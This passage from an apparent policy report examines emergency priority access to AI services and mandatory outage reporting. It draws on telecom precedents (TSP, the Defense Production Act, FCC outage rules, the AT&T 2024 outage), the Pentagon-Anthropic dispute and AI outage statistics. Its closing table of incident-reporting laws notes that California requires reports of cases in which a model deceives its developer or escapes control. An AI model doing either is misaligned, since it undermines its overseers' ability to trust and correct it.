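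Telecommunications Service Priority (TSP) covers the lines into an AI data center but excludes equipment on the customer's premises, so it would not protect the chips, power supply, cooling and software that provide the service. A TSP code would not have shortened the October 2025 Amazon outage, which began with a fault in the company's own systems. TSP also does not determine whose requests the model answers first once the line is working. An AI provider with only one or two routes into an important site should still request TSP, because it gives priority to repairing a cut cable.

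### Priority orders under the Defense Production Act

The Defense Production Act (DPA) of 1950 lets the President put government needs first even if nobody planned for it. Title I lets the President require companies to accept and prioritize contracts for materials and services that national defense requires, according to the Congressional Research Service's *The DPA Modernization Act of 2026* (2026). The Commerce Department's rules put orders rated DX ahead of those rated DO, and both ahead of unrated orders. A company that receives a rated order passes the rating on to its own suppliers, so an AI provider could, in principle, use the rating to get chips from its cloud host ahead of other tenants.

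The Act defines national defense broadly enough to include emergency preparedness and the protection of critical infrastructure. An order to keep a model running for power companies after a cyberattack might well qualify. In *Executive Orders on AI*, a Mercatus Center brief, Mehra (2025) argues for a narrower reading, in which the Act is a tool for supplying tangible goods in a crisis. Mehra objects to Joe Biden's use of it to make AI developers report on their models and tests.

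Mehra's argument is stronger against reporting duties than against priority orders. Title I mentions services, and the Act's definition of critical infrastructure includes "physical or cyber-based" systems, as Mehra acknowledges. Buying computing ahead of other customers also resembles buying ventilators much more than a reporting rule does. But Mehra also criticizes Biden's use of the Act during the 2022 baby formula shortage because parents could buy other brands. If a hospital can switch to another company's model, the case for compelling the first company is similarly weak.

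A DPA rating differs from TSP or WPS mainly in timing. The rating attaches to a contract that an official has to write, while a WPS call moves up the queue within seconds because the carrier activated the service months earlier. If an official sent a rated order on the morning of a disaster, the AI provider's lawyers would probably receive it before its engineers did, and the order would not identify which incoming requests came from an emergency room. Officials could place a rated order for reserve capacity before any disaster, but they would still have to build the enrollment list, the tags and the cap.

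Title VII of the Defense Production Act lets companies make voluntary agreements with the government to prepare for a crisis, including plans that might otherwise break antitrust law. Reuters' *Trump invokes Defense Production Act for munitions, supply chains* (2026) reported that Donald Trump invoked this power for munitions in June 2026, after finding that conditions might pose a direct threat to national defense. AI providers could use such an agreement to set a common tag and a common ranking before anyone needs them.

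### Is the Act in force?

The Defense Production Act was in force on December 5, 2026, but most of its powers were due to expire six days later. Congress has to renew them periodically and sometimes misses the deadline. Taxpayers for Common Sense, a budget watchdog, counts at least two lapses in the last 40 years, from October 1990 through August 1991 and from October through November 2025. In December 2025 Congress moved the expiry date from January 30 to September 30, 2026, according to the Congressional Research Service's *Reauthorizing the Defense Production Act* (2026).

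A stopgap spending law then moved it again, to December 11. The House passed the bill on September 1, and the text appears in that day's Congressional Record (2026). The White House announced the signing the next day, according to GovConWire's *New CR Blocks New Defense Production Starts*. The administration has kept using the Act. In October it announced up to $150 million for oil refineries under Title III, which covers financial support for industry, according to the Department of Energy's *Energy Department to Use Defense Production Act Funding to Restart American Refinery* (2026).

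A House bill, H.R. 7688, would extend the Act to September 2031 and narrow Title I so that the President could use priority orders only to address a declared national emergency, a declared natural disaster or a public health emergency. The House Financial Services Committee approved the bill 41 to 0 in April, but by mid-August nobody had introduced a Senate version. The limit would rule out a priority order for an ordinary AI outage. But it might constrain a determined President less than it seems, because Presidents keep dozens of national emergencies in effect at any time.

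An emergency scheme needs a firmer legal basis than the Defense Production Act. A hospital that enrolled in an AI priority program under the Act in the summer of 2025 could have found in October that its legal authority had lapsed.

### The Pentagon's dispute with Anthropic

In February 2026, officials threatened to use the Defense Production Act (DPA) against Anthropic. The dispute was about how the military could use Anthropic's model, Claude, not about server capacity. Anthropic's terms ruled out fully autonomous weapons and mass surveillance of Americans. In January, Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth had ordered that all the department's AI contracts allow "any lawful use" within 180 days, according to ASIS International's *Legal Report*. The two sides had been negotiating for months.

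On February 24 Hegseth met Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei. Officials at the meeting threatened to declare the company a supply-chain risk and to invoke the DPA so that the military could use the software without its agreement. Bloomberg Government's *US Warns Anthropic to Allow Unrestricted Use of AI by Military* (2026) attributed this account to people familiar with the matter, and AP's *What to know about Defense Protection Act and the Pentagon's Anthropic ultimatum* also reported that defense officials had raised the DPA. Anthropic's deadline was 5:01 p.m. that Friday. On Thursday Amodei said the talks had made "virtually no progress", according to Axios' *Congress rips Pentagon over "sophomoric" Anthropic fight* (2026).

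The government then carried out the threat to exclude Anthropic. On February 27 Trump told federal agencies to stop using its technology immediately. Hegseth directed the Pentagon to designate the company a supply-chain risk and to bar defense contractors and suppliers from working with it (Congressional Research Service, *Pentagon-Anthropic Dispute over Autonomous Weapon Systems*, 2026). The Pentagon formally notified Congress in early March.

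The two threats are hard to reconcile, because officials would have to argue that national defense requires a company's product to compel the company to supply the military, and that the same product endangers national defense to designate the company a supply-chain risk. The designation also had legal problems. The Council on Foreign Relations' *Anthropic's Standoff With the Pentagon Is a Test of U.S. Credibility* identified a defense procurement law as its most likely basis, and noted that the Pentagon had never publicly used that law against a company. The law applies only when less intrusive measures are not reasonably available.

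Whether the DPA threat would have survived in court depends on what officials would have demanded, as a commentary from the Institute for Law & AI points out. An order to sell the military the existing service ahead of other customers would have been close to the Act's normal use. An order to supply it without Anthropic's restrictions would have been harder to justify. The Commerce Department's rules let a supplier reject a rated order if the buyer won't meet its regular terms of sale, and the parties would have disputed whether a ban on certain uses is such a term. An order to retrain Claude so that it no longer refused certain tasks would have gone further still, since Anthropic did not sell such a product.

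The commentary concludes that Congress should set the rules for military AI, and some members have tried to do so. Among other things, Senator Elissa Slotkin's AI Guardrails Act would bar the Pentagon from using AI to authorize nuclear launches, according to MeriTalk.

The dispute shows a risk of priority access, because a government that can put itself first in the queue can also use that power as leverage to demand different terms. The President's order also cut federal users off from a model that many of them relied on, and a priority tag would not have kept it available to them.

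### Are government contracts enough?

There is a good case for leaving all this to contracts. The government can already buy reserved capacity and separate deployments, and carriers provide GETS under contracts alone. AI providers already sell priority openly, so they don't need the legal permission that the FCC gave carriers. Contracts are also quicker to change than FCC rules, so an agency that wants a new model can put it in the next contract.

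Contracts work less well for users other than federal agencies. A rural hospital or a small water utility can't afford to pay for idle chips all year in case of an earthquake, and may not know which AI company its software relies on. Separate contracts also don't settle which customer gets priority if a fire destroys a data center where several have reserved capacity. A contract can also end at a bad time. Anthropic's federal business unraveled within days of an ultimatum, and priority calling ended on several regional networks when a CISA contract lapsed.

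The five questions help to separate the parts that contracts could handle from the parts that need a common rule.

Congestion is fairly easy to measure. A provider can count refused requests and time its answers, and it can report both separately for priority users. It is harder to notice when a provider saves capacity by switching priority users to a weaker model, so the contract or rule would have to name the model they are entitled to.

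AI providers need a tag that works across companies to identify priority users reliably. A contract with one provider won't establish such a tag, because software makers and cloud hosts also have to pass it along. This is the best argument for a common standard, although the companies could write one under a voluntary agreement without waiting for the FCC.

A provider that controls enough chips can give emergency users priority today. One that rents them can move emergency requests up its own queue, but it can't get more chips during a shortage unless its host also gives it priority. A provider that promises such priority should therefore state how much capacity it has to keep that promise and where that capacity is.

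Open-weight models reduce the need for priority access. A hospital that runs a small model on its own computers doesn't have to compete for capacity when public AI services are full. However, it needs the machines and someone to maintain them, and the local model may be worse at difficult work. For a few essential tasks, paying for a local model may be a better use of public money than providing priority access through a national system.

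Misuse is the hardest problem to solve by contract, as the Anthropic dispute suggests. A priority program should set only the order in which a provider answers requests. It should not give the government power to change the provider's safety rules or see what other users ask. If the office that assigns priority also negotiates military contracts, companies will have reason to suspect that it will use one role as leverage in the other.

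On balance, contracts are enough for federal agencies for now. For hospitals, utilities and local emergency offices, the government could start by copying GETS, with a federally funded pool of AI capacity that eligible organizations can join before a disaster. The pool would need a cap based on computing used and a common tag to identify priority requests. A legal duty on every AI provider to offer priority access would be premature until someone shows that congestion, rather than faulty software or a lost data center, is what stops emergency users from getting answers.

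## How mandatory outage reporting works in telecommunications

Carriers must report large telephone outages to the FCC, so the agency can usually find out whether congestion, faulty software or a cut cable was the cause. AI providers in the United States have no comparable general duty, which is one reason it is hard to say what most often stops emergency users from getting answers. Carriers file their reports in the Network Outage Reporting System (NORS). In disasters, a separate system, the Disaster Information Reporting System (DIRS), collects daily reports on damage and repairs. The rules for both are in Part 4 of Title 47 of the Code of Federal Regulations. eCFR's *Disruptions to Communications* sets out that part as it stood in August 2026.

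### Which outages a carrier must report

Part 4 defines an outage as a significant degradation in a user's ability to make and keep a connection because a provider's network has failed or is working badly. Under the general test, a provider must report an outage that lasts at least 30 minutes and potentially affects at least 900,000 user-minutes.

An outage comes to 900,000 user-minutes if it affects 30,000 users for 30 minutes, 7,500 users for two hours, or 625 users for a day. For telephone service, the company counts every phone number the outage could have affected, including those of people who never tried to call. A mobile carrier that loses a switch estimates the number of users by multiplying the number of large cell sites it lost by its average number of users per site.

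The test is easy to apply, but it misses some serious outages. A failure that cuts off 20 million people for 29 minutes is too short to require a report. A town with 500 phone numbers could lose service for 29 hours without reaching the threshold of 900,000 user-minutes.

Several other triggers cover services where smaller or different failures matter. In each case the outage must last at least 30 minutes.

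| What fails | What else makes the outage reportable |
|---|---|
| Calls to a 911 center | It potentially affects 900,000 user-minutes, and the carrier can't reroute all the callers |
| Routers that direct 911 calls | At least one can no longer process calls |
| Caller's number or location sent to 911 | It potentially affects 900,000 user-minutes |
| 988, the suicide and crisis line | It potentially affects 900,000 user-minutes |
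| Airport communications | It cuts at least half of an airport's air traffic control links, or knocks out its radar |
| Military bases, nuclear plants and other sites with top repair priority | It potentially affects any one of them |
| Major transport links | It costs at least 667 OC3-minutes |

An OC3 is a circuit that carries about 155 megabits per second, and OC3-minutes are the number of lost circuits multiplied by the length of the outage in minutes. Losing 23 OC3s for half an hour is enough to pass the threshold. That is not much capacity today, since a single 10-gigabit link equals 64 OC3s and passes the threshold once it has been down for 30 minutes.

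The airport trigger also covers two cases that the table omits. An outage that affects an airport counts if the carrier's staff know of any media attention to it, or if the Federal Aviation Administration calls the carrier's managers to ask about it. Mobile and satellite companies are exempt from this trigger, but a mobile carrier must report the loss of a switching center for 30 minutes, no matter how few people it served.

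### One report from start to finish

Suppose a backhoe cuts a telephone company's cable at 9:00 a.m. and takes out 20,000 phone numbers. By 9:30 the outage has reached 600,000 user-minutes (the phone numbers affected multiplied by the minutes elapsed), which is below the FCC's reporting threshold of 900,000. It reaches the threshold at 9:45, and the company then has 120 minutes to notify the FCC.

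In the notification, the company gives its name and a contact person, says when and where the outage began, and briefly describes the problem and its effect on service. The company can withdraw the filing if it later finds that the outage fell below the threshold.

The company must file an initial report within 72 hours, with all the relevant information it has by then. The final report is due within 30 days and must be complete, with corrections for anything that has changed. The person who files the final report swears that it is true and must have authority to legally bind the company. All three filings also state why the outage was reportable, how many customers it may have affected and whether it disrupted 911, according to the Congressional Research Service's *Cellular Network Outage Reporting and Restoration During Disasters* (2025).

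These deadlines suit how engineers learn about a failure. After two hours, they may know only that calls are failing, and it can take weeks to find out why the backup route failed too.

If the cut also stopped calls from reaching a 911 center, the company would have to notify the center by phone and in writing as soon as possible, and no later than 30 minutes after discovering a qualifying outage. It would have to share what it knows about the cause, the area affected, the likely effect on calls and the expected repair time, and send a first update within two hours. A 911 outage qualifies only after it has lasted 30 minutes, so a center could legally receive its first warning an hour after calls began to fail.

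Internet telephone companies have more time to report outages. A company that loses service completely has 24 hours to notify the FCC if the outage meets the general test. If the outage affects 911 or 988, it has 240 minutes. It files no initial report, only a final one within 30 days. The general test does not apply when service is degraded but not lost. The company must still warn the affected 911 center within 30 minutes, so the center may learn of the problem hours before the FCC does.

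A company must report outages on any facilities it uses, including ones it leases. A small phone company that rents space on someone else's cable therefore can't leave the reporting to the owner. The FCC defends this rule by arguing that the owner often can't tell which of the small company's customers lost service.

### Who can read the reports

A good outage report describes which equipment failed and what else stopped working as a result. Like a list of TSP lines, it could help an attacker, and it could also help a competitor win customers, so the FCC presumes that the reports are confidential. If someone asks to inspect one, the FCC notifies the company that filed it.

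Until 2021 the FCC shared the reports only with the Department of Homeland Security. It now gives direct access to federal, state, tribal and territorial agencies that certify a need to know. According to the Congressional Research Service, the conditions include a limit of five user accounts per agency and annual security training. An agency can pass information to others, such as a local emergency office, that need it for a specific public safety event under way or imminent. The recipients must destroy it afterwards.

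Agencies may publish figures only if the figures combine data from at least four providers and make it impossible to identify any of them. Because there are three national mobile carriers, that condition is hard to meet for mobile service in many places. Residents can't use these reports to find out which company's network fails most often.

### Daily reports during disasters

Carriers must report in NORS when their own network fails, whereas the FCC activates DIRS by issuing a notice that names the affected counties. It may do so before or during a disaster, either on its own initiative or together with state officials, the Federal Emergency Management Agency (FEMA) or CISA. Carriers in those counties then report every day until the FCC ends the activation, even if nothing has changed. Activation also triggers mobile carriers' mutual aid duties.

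NORS is mostly for learning why service failed and whom the failure affected, while emergency managers use DIRS to see what is working now. The FCC publishes a daily summary that shows, for example, how many cell sites are down in each county, without naming the companies.

The FCC set up the Disaster Information Reporting System (DIRS) as a voluntary system in 2007, after Hurricane Katrina. It became mandatory in February 2025 for cable, wireline, wireless and internet telephone companies. Broadcasters, satellite operators and broadband providers can still choose whether to take part. No satellite operator has ever filed a report, according to *Resilient Networks* (2026), an order the FCC adopted that May.

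That order replaced ten worksheets with a single form and gave companies that fill it in by hand a one-click option for days when nothing has changed. It excused companies that own no equipment in the disaster area, such as mobile brands that resell another carrier's service. These companies must still report in NORS. The order also dropped a final report that had been due within 24 hours of deactivation, because carriers' repair estimates at that stage were often wrong and could send crews to the wrong places.

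The FCC added a requirement that operators of special networks for first responders report on those networks separately. The best known of these networks is FirstNet, which AT&T runs for police, fire and ambulance services across the country. The FCC set the start date as November 30, 2026, or later if the software or the required paperwork review was not finished by then.

For smaller disasters the FCC can activate DIRS-Lite, in which carriers volunteer information by email or phone but must still file in NORS. In a full activation, carriers that report to DIRS on time can skip NORS for outages in the same area if the first daily report is due before the NORS filing would be. That report is due the day after activation, so a carrier whose network fails a few hours after the FCC's notice may still have to file a NORS notification that afternoon.

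### How coverage grew, and why it stops short of broadband

The FCC first required outage reports in 1992, from wireline telephone companies. After the attacks of September 11, 2001, damaged phone lines and disrupted mobile service in Lower Manhattan, the FCC created the Network Outage Reporting System (NORS) in 2004 and extended the duty to wireless, cable and satellite companies. It added internet telephony in 2012 and undersea cables in 2016. Undersea cable owners must report a break even if all the traffic takes another route. In 2023 the FCC adopted the reporting trigger for outages affecting the 988 suicide and crisis line.

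The main gap in the reporting rules is broadband. The general test counts user-minutes of telephone service, so a company often has nothing to report when its customers lose internet access but can still make calls. The FCC learns of some broadband failures indirectly, because a broken transport link may exceed the OC3 threshold and a failed home connection usually cuts off internet phone service too.

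The gap has lasted partly because the FCC built the rules around telephone calls and access to 911. Broadband would need its own definition of an outage, since a connection too slow for a video consultation can still deliver email. The FCC's legal authority is less settled over broadband than over telephone service, because the agency has reclassified broadband several times. Carriers also resist any new reporting duties.

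Recent changes have made the gap slightly wider. In 2024 the FCC asked for comments on extending disaster reporting to broadband. In May 2026 it instead made the DIRS questions about broadband users voluntary, except for companies that receive certain subsidies in Puerto Rico and the U.S. Virgin Islands. Two bills in Congress, S. 725 and H.R. 5200, would require the FCC to publish yearly figures on outages after disasters, including broadband outages. Versions of both failed in the two previous Congresses.

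### The AT&T outage of February 2024

At 2:42 a.m. Central time on February 22, 2024, an AT&T employee connected a new, misconfigured piece of equipment to the company's mobile network during routine maintenance. The error spread to other equipment, and three minutes later the network went into a protective mode that disconnected every device. The FCC's *February 22, 2024 AT&T Mobility Network Outage Report and Findings* (2024) gives the number as more than 125 million devices, across all 50 states. The outage became reportable once it had lasted 30 minutes, by which time it had reached more than 4,000 times the user-minute threshold.

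AT&T took nearly two hours to undo the change and at least 12 to restore service fully. Recovery took most of that time because every phone tried to register with the network again at once, which overloaded AT&T's registration systems. The outage blocked more than 92 million voice calls and more than 25,000 calls to 911. A phone that has lost its own network can normally use any available network to call 911, but phones that connected to an AT&T tower could not get through.

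Emergency users did better than the public because AT&T chose to restore FirstNet first, not because the priority programs were designed to ensure it. AT&T had FirstNet equipment working by 5:00 a.m. but didn't tell FirstNet customers about the outage until 5:53 a.m. WPS didn't help disconnected phones, and WPS calls on AT&T's network fell to less than two thirds of their usual number.

FCC staff examined AT&T's outage reports and written answers and interviewed its employees. They found that nobody had reviewed the change, although AT&T's procedures required a colleague to do so. A different employee then loaded it onto the live network, even though AT&T's systems should have blocked any change that lacked proof of approval. Laboratory tests had missed the problem, and other equipment lacked a control that would have stopped the error from spreading. AT&T had also not prepared for what would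 happen when the protective mode ended.

This account is much more useful than "equipment configuration error". It is public because the FCC chose to publish its findings in July 2024, while AT&T's own filings remain confidential.

Within 48 hours, AT&T searched its network for equipment that lacked the control and installed the control where it was missing. It later made it impossible to start maintenance until someone confirms that the review has taken place. In November the FCC issued a notice to the whole industry, *Public Safety and Homeland Security Bureau Encourages Communications Service Providers to Implement* (2024). It listed practices that had been available for almost a decade or more and could have prevented or limited the outage, such as testing a change before and after installation.

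The staff also referred the case to the FCC's Enforcement Bureau for possible violations of the reporting and 911 rules. The FCC does not appear to have announced a result. It has punished other failures. For example, the cable company Charter agreed to pay $15 million to settle an investigation into its compliance with the outage notice rules (Insurance Journal, 2024).

### Whether reporting prevents outages

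In theory, outage reports show why networks fail, experts turn the lessons into recommended practices, and carriers adopt them. In its May 2026 order, the FCC said that NORS works this way and has created a "data-driven, self-improvement model". The phrase comes from the FCC's 2004 order creating NORS, so it can only describe experience with the older wireline reports. The FCC offered no measurements of what has happened since.

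AT&T's record suggests that the last step is weak. In March 2017, nearly all customers who used its newer voice network lost 911 service for five hours. The FCC studied the NORS reports and traced the failure to an error AT&T could probably have avoided. In August 2023, a contractor's technician accidentally disabled part of the network during a test that had skipped the usual technical review. The FCC's *AT&T Enterprises, LLC* (2024) records that AT&T later settled an investigation into whether it had failed to deliver 911 calls and to warn the centers in time. The nationwide outage happened six months after the technician's mistake, again after a skipped review.

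Three failures at one very large company don't show that reporting is useless, because nobody can count the outages that better practices prevented. AT&T's quick repair in 2024 isn't evidence in favor of reporting either, because the company found and closed the gap within 48 hours, before its initial report to the FCC was due.

The FCC's *Facilitating Implementation of Next Generation 911 Services (NG911)* (2026) says that major 911 outages affecting several states have increased over the past decade. Over the same period, 911 centers have been moving from old telephone equipment to internet-based systems, which could easily explain the rise. A fair test of mandatory reporting would compare similar networks with and without a duty to report, or follow each type of failure over many years. Outside researchers can't do this with the carriers' filings because the filings are confidential.

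The evidence that reporting reduces outages is therefore weak, but there is better evidence that investigating outages shows regulators where to act. A violent storm in 2012 left millions of people without 911 service, some for several days. The FCC investigated and concluded that recommended practices would have avoided much of the damage, and in 2013 it required key 911 companies to adopt them or justify an alternative. By 2026 it could see that many newer outages had started in systems those rules did not cover, so it extended the rules. Without outage information, the FCC would probably have taken longer to notice these problems, though the benefit depended on its willingness to make recommended practices mandatory.

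### The dispute over paperwork

Carriers complain that outage reports take staff away from repairs, the same complaint they make about the TSP repair times that DHS wanted. The dispute intensified in April 2025, when the FCC invited companies to name rules they wanted repealed. Broadband Breakfast's *Voice Providers, Public Safety at Odds on Loosening Outage Reporting* (2025) reported that trade groups wanted more than 30 minutes to warn 911 centers, or a looser deadline for the final disaster report. NTCA, which represents rural broadband companies, said daily disaster reports were a heavy burden on small businesses. At such companies, the few engineers who know what is broken often have to repair it too.

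The Association of Public Safety Communications Officials, whose members run 911 centers, opposed any weakening of the 911 notices. Its chief executive, Mel Maier, said timely information lets centers act to keep 911 service running. New York's utility regulator said less reporting would delay help from state and local authorities. A communications workers' union urged the FCC not to repeal the rules wholesale.

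The two sides were partly arguing about different documents. The complaint about duplication is strongest against the old DIRS forms, which required providers to enter the same facts on several worksheets and resellers to describe equipment they didn't own. The complaint is weak against the 911 notice, because dispatchers can't learn from FCC filings in time that callers aren't getting through, and a 911 center that doesn't know about an outage can't give the public another number to call.

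The clerical cost appears small, based on the FCC's figures. The FCC assumes that a carrier needs ten minutes a day for each affected county, at $35.22 an hour, and that an average activation lasts 14 days. On those assumptions, daily reports by all carriers with their own equipment cost about $537,000 a year nationwide before the 2026 changes. That estimate is probably too low, because it includes the time an office worker spends typing but not the time of the engineer who supplies the facts. However, a carrier needs most of those facts anyway to plan its repairs.

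In 2026 the FCC gave the carriers much of what they wanted on DIRS but little on NORS. It refused to suspend NORS filings during DIRS-Lite activations, because it would have lost information about the causes of outages when they are most likely. It also refused to exempt resellers from NORS and left the 911 notices unchanged.

The carriers' claim of duplication was weakest for the first responder networks. AT&T argued that its ordinary disaster reports already covered FirstNet's equipment and that FirstNet users could check the network's status on a private website. The FCC answered that a fire department on one network may need to reach a police force on another, and neither can see the other's status page. To limit the extra work, it let operators whose emergency and commercial networks were in the same condition simply say so. Government agencies had often asked the FCC for FirstNet's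 status in disasters, but no operator of a first responder network had ever voluntarily reported that network's status in DIRS.

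## What an outage report for AI services would contain

On the morning of September 3, 2026, Claude, Grok and ChatGPT failed at overlapping times. Outages at any one of them are common, but *Widespread AI outage underway* (Walker, 2026) called it unusual for all three to go down at once. Because there were no mandatory reports, the public had to piece together what happened from status pages, spokespeople and a post on X.

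### The failures of September 3

In the table, the companies' accounts come from Xinhua's *Major U.S. AI platforms hit by near-simultaneous outages* (2026) and CircleID's *ChatGPT, Claude and Grok Suffer Overlapping Service Outages*, and the length of the Grok outage comes from Ticong's *ChatGPT, Claude, Grok, and Gemini Hit by Rare Overlapping Outages* (2026). Times are Eastern.

| Service | Company | Began | Ended | Length | Company's explanation |
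|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude | Anthropic | About 9:23 a.m. | 12:16 p.m. | 2 h 53 min | An infrastructure issue |
| Grok | SpaceXAI | 9:30 a.m. | 1:07 p.m. | 3 h 37 min | An outage at its Memphis compute center |
| ChatGPT and Codex | OpenAI | 10:43 a.m. | 11:17 a.m. | 34 min to the first fix | A routing error |

OpenAI later recorded a second period of errors. Ticong calculated that all three services had problems at the same time for 93 minutes, from the start of OpenAI's incident to the end of Claude's. If ChatGPT's incident ended with the first fix, the overlap was only 34 minutes. A reporting rule would have to define when an incident ends, because these two figures differ by almost a factor of three.

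No company has confirmed a common cause, but the Claude and Grok outages may well have had one. Epoch AI's *Colossus 1* (2026) describes a Memphis data center whose chips SpaceXAI owns and Anthropic uses, and in May Anthropic agreed to take all of the center's capacity. *SpaceXAI apologizes for outage that affected Grok and other 'compute partners'* (Bell, 2026) reports that SpaceXAI apologized to its "impacted compute partners" after the outage. But the apology didn't name Anthropic or Colossus 1, and Anthropic didn't name an outside supplier.

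ChatGPT's outage is harder to connect to the other two. ITPro's *AI is increasingly becoming operational infrastructure rather than a productivity add-on* relayed a theory from users on X that people who couldn't reach Grok or Claude had switched to ChatGPT and overloaded it. The timing fits, since ChatGPT failed more than an hour after the others. OpenAI blamed a routing error and didn't mention a surge. Knowing how many requests per minute ChatGPT was receiving just before it failed would largely settle the matter.

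Some users also reported trouble with Google's Gemini, but Google acknowledged no incident and its cloud status history showed none that day. The public status systems of Amazon Web Services, Microsoft Azure and Cloudflare showed no major failure either.

The disruption also affected companies that build on these models. Pingoru's *Elevated errors for Anthropic Models* (2026) reports that Cursor, a coding tool, had a major incident lasting 2 hours and 14 minutes, which it blamed on an "upstream Anthropic issue". Cursor's first notice came 51 minutes after Anthropic's. A hospital whose software depends on Claude might have waited just as long to learn why the software had stopped working.

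### How often AI services fail

The most complete count of outages is in *AIDA* (Wu, 2026), an archive covering 30 AI and infrastructure companies from January 2025 to October 2026. *AIDA* combines official status reports, engineering postmortems and reports from monitoring sites, with duplicates merged. It lists 727 incidents at Anthropic and 650 at OpenAI, roughly one a day at each.

Many of these were brief or minor. Wu separately counted disruptions that mattered to software developers and lasted between one hour and 24 hours:

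| Company | Disruptions of 1 to 24 hours | Total hours | Average length |
|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | 303 | 838.2 | 2 h 46 min |
| OpenAI | 175 | 887.0 | 5 h 4 min |
| xAI (Grok) | 61 | 234.4 | 3 h 51 min |
| Google | 37 | 217.7 | 5 h 53 min |

The averages leave out incidents shorter than an hour or longer than a day, so they are not typical repair times. They also depend on how candid each company is, since a provider that posts every small problem will look worse than one that posts only the big ones.

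Recent AI service incidents have varied in length. IsAIDownNow's *ChatGPT problems on 23 November 2026* (2026) records 49 minutes of errors on ChatGPT's paid plans, and its *ChatGPT problems on 25 November 2026* (2026) records another incident that lasted 4 hours and 24 minutes. Both were much shorter than AT&T's February 2024 outage, which lasted at least 12 hours, but AT&T has incidents less often.

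User complaints suggest that AI outages are getting worse. ICTbusiness' *AI Platform Outages Surge as Adoption Grows* reported that Ookla, the company behind the outage tracker Downdetector, counted the days on which an AI app drew more than ten times its own median number of complaints. Across four major apps, such days rose from six in the first quarter of 2025 to 51 in the first quarter of 2026, and Claude accounted for 39 of the 51. Part of the rise is probably due to growth in the number of users, since an app that has gained users will more easily exceed a median that includes last year's lower counts.

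The causes are much less clear than the frequency. Among the longer disruptions for which a cause was available, Wu attributed 27 percent to a cloud supplier, 20 percent to a new release or a changed setting, 19 percent to overload, 15 percent to software bugs and 14 percent to network routing. But 95 percent of the companies' status reports give no root cause, so these shares describe a small and perhaps unrepresentative minority. If they are roughly right, priority access would address the roughly one-fifth of longer disruptions caused by overload, and the rest would need better repairs, backups or testing.

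Researchers inside the industry have seen more than outsiders, who mostly have to work from what the companies publish. *An Empirical Study of Production Incidents in Generative AI Cloud Services* (2025) examined incidents at Microsoft and found that infrastructure was the main cause in services that run language models, and that the time needed to contain an incident differed significantly from that in other cloud services. *An Empirical Characterization of Outages and Incidents in Public Services* (Chu, Talluri and colleagues, 2025) used what OpenAI, Anthropic and Character.AI had published.

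The information companies publish varies by incident. After a failure in December 2025, Anthropic explained within about an hour of full recovery that a routing misconfiguration had dropped traffic to its servers (Anthropic's *Elevated errors across many models* (2025)). It attributed a failure that October to an "upstream provider error" that had exposed a weakness in its own systems, but did not name the provider (Anthropic's *Claude.ai, Claude Code, API, and console are experiencing degraded service*). Each explanation is a few sentences long, which is more than most incidents get.

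### Applying the telephone threshold

Telephone carriers must report an outage that lasts at least 30 minutes and potentially affects 900,000 user-minutes. The ChatGPT incident of November 23 lasted 49 minutes. OpenAI didn't say how many people had errors, so suppose that 10 million people were using the service and 5 percent of them were affected:

10,000,000 × 0.05 × 49 = 24,500,000 user-minutes

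That is 27 times the FCC's threshold of 900,000 user-minutes. The incident would have passed the threshold in less than two minutes and become reportable once it had lasted half an hour. At the time, IsAIDownNow showed only that some users were reporting problems.

At a service with 10 million people online, a failure that lasts 30 minutes is reportable if it affects 30,000 of them, or 0.3 percent. If it lasts an hour, 0.15 percent is enough. At a large provider, the user-minute threshold therefore excludes almost no failures that last at least half an hour. Anthropic had about 14 disruptions of an hour or more each month in Wu's archive. If all of them qualified and each needed the three filings that telephone companies make, Anthropic would file about 41 documents a month, and regulators would soon stop reading them closely.

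The result also depends heavily on who counts as a user. Telephone companies count even customers who made no calls during the outage. If the AI service had 200 million account holders, and 5 percent of them would have met errors had they logged in, the same failure would come to 490 million user-minutes, or 544 times the threshold. The provider can't count people who use the service through a business customer's software, because it sees only the software maker's account.

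### Other measures

Failed requests are the easiest thing to count because the provider's servers already log them. Counting them also avoids confusing requests with users. If 5 percent of requests fail at random and each user sends 20, 64 percent of users will see at least one error (1 − 0.95²⁰). A company could accurately describe that incident as affecting either 5 percent of its requests or most of its users.

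Raw failure counts can also mislead, because one nurse's question might appear as five failures if the software keeps resending it. The rule should require providers to count the original request once and record separately whether it eventually succeeded. It should also require results by model and type of customer, because a provider could report 99 percent success overall on a day when the one model a hospital uses was down. OpenAI warns that its published availability figures combine all tiers, models and error types, and that a particular customer's experience may differ (OpenAI's *Errors on API Endpoints* (2025)).

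A reporting threshold based only on a percentage of users would miss some large failures. At a service with 10 million users, a 5 percent threshold would exclude a failure that cut off 400,000 people for a day. The best design probably combines a percentage with a fixed number of users, so that a failure counts if it passes either one, and adds a minimum size so that small startups needn't report every minor outage.

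The number of people affected matters less when the customer is a hospital or an emergency dispatcher. The telephone rules already require reports of outages at a nuclear plant or a military base with top repair priority, however few people they affect. An AI version could identify such customers from the enrollment list for priority access. If an enrolled emergency service lost its model for 30 minutes, the provider would have to report it, even if nobody else noticed. Software makers would have to tell the provider which of their customers are enrolled, and the provider would have to warn those software makers directly, because they can switch the hospital to an alternative.

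How much people depend on a model also varies with what they use it for. Wu compared AI outages with activity on Ethereum, a public blockchain where people write programs that trade automatically. On the day of an eight-hour disruption at Anthropic or OpenAI, the number of addresses releasing a new trading program fell by about a third, but trading by existing programs didn't change. The developers needed AI to write the programs but not to run them, and there were signs that they caught up on the third day. A dispatcher who needs an answer immediately can't catch up later, so an hour of lost service should have more weight when it affects dispatchers than when it affects developers. Financial traders are an unusual group, though, and nobody seems to have done a similar study of hospitals.

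Loss of quality is the hardest case to capture. After a faulty update, a model could answer every request on time but get drug doses wrong twice as often, and the error logs would show no problem. To detect this, a provider could run the same test questions on the live service every hour and report any drop in the score that is larger than the usual variation and lasts, say, two hours. Suppose a model normally gets 940 of 1,000 questions right, give or take 15. A lasting fall to 860 would be worth reporting, but 930 would be within the usual variation. The test would miss problems in subjects it doesn't cover, and a company that chose its own questions could choose easy ones. Even so, an imperfect test is better than relying on patients to report wrong doses.

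### Safety incidents are a separate matter

Several laws already require AI companies to report incidents, but these laws mostly concern harm from a running model. The table shows the main duties.

| Law | What the company must report | To whom | How soon |
|---|---|---|---|
| California SB 53 | Death or injury from stolen or altered weights or from loss of control, harm from a catastrophic risk, and some cases in which a model deceives its developer | The state Office of Emergency Services | 15 days, or 24 hours to a suitable authority, such as the police, if someone is in imminent danger |
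| New York RAISE Act | Critical safety incidents, broadly as in California | A new office in the Department of Financial Services | 72 hours |
| EU AI Act and its code of practice, for the most powerful general-purpose models | Serious incidents | The EU's AI Office and, where appropriate, national authorities | 2 days for critical infrastructure, 5 for serious security breaches, 10 for deaths, 15 for other serious harm |
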